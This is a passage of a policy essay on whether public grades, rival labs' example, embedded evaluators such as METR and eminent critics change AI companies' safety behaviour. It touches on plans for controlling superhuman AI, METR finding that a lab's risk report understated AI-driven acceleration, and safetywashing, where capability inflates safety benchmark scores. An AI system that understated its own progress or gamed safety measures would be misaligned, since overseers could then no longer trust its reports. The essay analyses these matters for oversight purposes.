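A grade can embarrass a company only if people the company cares about take it seriously. Axios noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator in the December 2025 grading was whether companies had endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organized. The French company Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the approach penalizes labs that let anyone download and modify their models. The institute has acknowledged that it grades Chinese companies on kinds of self-governance that are much less common in China, where the state already regulates advanced AI.

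The top three companies might care more, but they already lead, and the index compares them mainly with companies that do worse. No company got above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much smarter than people, and a poor grade isn't very shameful when every company gets one.

### Grades for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids some of these problems because its questions are simpler. Academics at Stanford and other universities check whether each developer discloses 100 specific things, such as how it built its model and how people use the model. In the first edition in 2023, the highest scores among the 10 companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

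The grades seemed to work at first. All eight companies that the researchers had graded before did better in the second edition, in May 2024, gaining an average of 19 points, though OpenAI gained only one. But the researchers had also started asking companies to submit reports about themselves, which made it easy to earn points by disclosing something new.

The average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies, four of them new to the index, but the newcomers can't account for the whole drop. If the nine returning companies had still averaged 58, the newcomers would have needed to score about zero on average, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14.

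Some of the rest came from tougher grading. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers tightened the criteria for several indicators, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. Even so, Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide incentives. A public ranking is supposed to be such an incentive. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports in 2025, but Anthropic, the leader on the safety index, did not.

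### Did other labs copy Anthropic's safety policy?

A lab can also try to influence its rivals through its own conduct. Anthropic has long hoped to start a "race to the top," in which competitors match its safety measures so that they don't look careless. The usual example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to pause if those capabilities got ahead of its safeguards.

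Other labs did publish similar policies.

- *December 2023.* OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework.
- *May 2024.* Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish policies of their own before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.
- *February 2025.* Meta published a framework, and xAI published a draft.

The policies share a basic design in which stronger safeguards apply once a model crosses a danger threshold. The labs seem to have copied one another, but they also had common advisers and deadlines. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write its policy and promoted the idea to the other labs. The British government asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced in October that it was working on one. Most of the later policies appeared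 just before a summit, though a company that feared looking worse than Anthropic had no reason to wait for one.

Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a framework in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

By 2025, a lab could base its safety policy on the law instead of on a rival's policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws first on the European code of practice and second on what existing policies have in common. The labs' policies came before the code, so their biggest influence may have been to give regulators something workable to write into rules. That would be an achievement for Anthropic, but other companies would then be following the law, not trying to keep up with a respected peer.

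#### The retreat in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would no longer unilaterally hold off on developing a new model simply because it didn't yet know how to make that model safe.

The safety index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Some of the companies' promises now depend on what competitors do. If this is a race to the bottom, OpenAI moved before Anthropic. Its April 2025 framework already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

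Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much for breaking a prominent promise, although the threat of disgrace was supposed to make such promises hard to break. The index's reviewers called the industry's changes "moving goalposts" and urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. Yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, because the panel was also judging the rest of the policy, including new commitments to outside audits. Anthropic still led the index by a comfortable margin, and the table of grades didn't show what had happened to the pledge.

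Enforcement may also have encouraged vaguer promises. Once California required companies to follow their own frameworks, a company that clearly promised to pause took on more legal risk than one with a loose policy. It isn't known whether this influenced Anthropic. But the difference in risk suggests that a law against breaking promises works best when it also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

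### Evaluators inside the labs

Most graders have to rely on what companies publish, but in October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

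METR now works inside both companies, which brings them slightly closer to the nuclear industry's system, where one group of inspectors sees every plant. But METR still doesn't rank the labs in front of one another, and each lab can decide how much METR sees.

METR has criticized a lab that hosted it. On November 5 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was speeding up the research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good safety reason, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking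 the estimate.

Five days later Anthropic declared that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Public criticism from a respected evaluator may have forced the admission, but the timing alone does not establish this.

But Anthropic made the disclosure in an amended securities filing, shortly before selling shares to the public. A company at that stage has to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if the filing misleads them. Those rules applied whatever METR wrote. METR's report could have increased the legal risk of staying silent, because a public warning from an expert makes it much harder for a company to argue later that it didn't know. If that is why Anthropic made the disclosure, embarrassment may have had little to do with it.

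Anthropic also gave a different reason from METR's, saying its decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. So it accepted that the threshold applied without accepting that its August report had been wrong. A company that wanted METR's good opinion above all would probably have conceded that the report was wrong too.

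The arrangement is still a better test of peer pressure than a letter grade. METR's staff know the work, see much of the evidence and have their own reputation to protect, since nobody would trust an evaluator that never found fault. If labs start correcting their internal reports because they expect METR to read them, that would matter a great deal. Outsiders could check for this by seeing whether METR's later reviews find fewer understatements.

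### Fields medalists against famous problems

Labs also seek admiration for what their models can do, and some eminent mathematicians have asked them to stop seeking it by using famous problems as benchmarks. On September 11, 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The paper accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that using them as benchmarks harms mathematics because the real goal is understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

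More solutions followed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Understanding AI covered the proof under the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

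Few critics could have had more standing in their field, yet at least one leading lab kept publishing the kind of result they had objected to. This is probably partly because a proof, like Brennan and Pettit's pianist, impresses people whatever the motive. Mathematicians can disapprove of how a company chose its problem and still admire the answer. Anthropic also had to consider a wider audience, including investors, since its shares had started trading the day before the first proof came out.

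This doesn't directly test whether disapproval from eminent people could make a lab safer. The medalists objected that the work would harm mathematics, not that it was dangerous, and many people at a lab could sincerely disagree that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does harm. The work may also have been well under way by September, and giving up a nearly finished proof of that importance would be a much larger sacrifice than most safety measures require. We also don't know whether other labs dropped similar projects, because nobody would announce that.

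The episode shows that a declaration can do little when the behavior it condemns also brings fame. A safety appeal to withhold a record-breaking model would face the same difficulty. Labs would be more likely to heed an appeal for something that doesn't require them to give up fame, such as reporting incidents promptly.

### When a safety image is useful

Critics who accuse labs of safetywashing worry that labs care too much about looking safe, because they can benefit from that image without being safe.

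In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A lab can therefore train a stronger model, as it was going to do anyway, and present the better score as progress on safety. Some of the same researchers later helped create MASK, the test xAI uses, partly to measure honesty separately from ability.

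The wider argument is about what a lab gains from a safe image. The image helps it recruit people who care about safety, and their talent may end up making its models more powerful. It can also give the lab influence over the law, although critics disagree about how. The reviewers for the safety index complain that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI offer reassurances that their companies' conduct and positions on legislation contradict. On this view, a safe image helps a company argue that it doesn't need strict rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes nearly the opposite accusation. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he called Dario Amodei's November plan for new legislation "regulatory capture," meaning that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors.

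Labs reply that they can't make advanced AI safe without building it. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so a lab has to build such models to study them. It also needs to sell them to pay for the work. As for lobbying, Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic too, by requiring outside testing and letting the government block risky training. A company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to request this.

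As with the staff letter in July, either conscience or self-interest could lead a company to support rules that apply to everyone. A lab reveals more about its motives when it accepts a burden that its rivals don't have to bear. Anthropic withdrew a promise of that kind in February, which is the critics' best evidence. The evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it later gave METR enough access to contradict it in public, just before the largest sale of shares in history.
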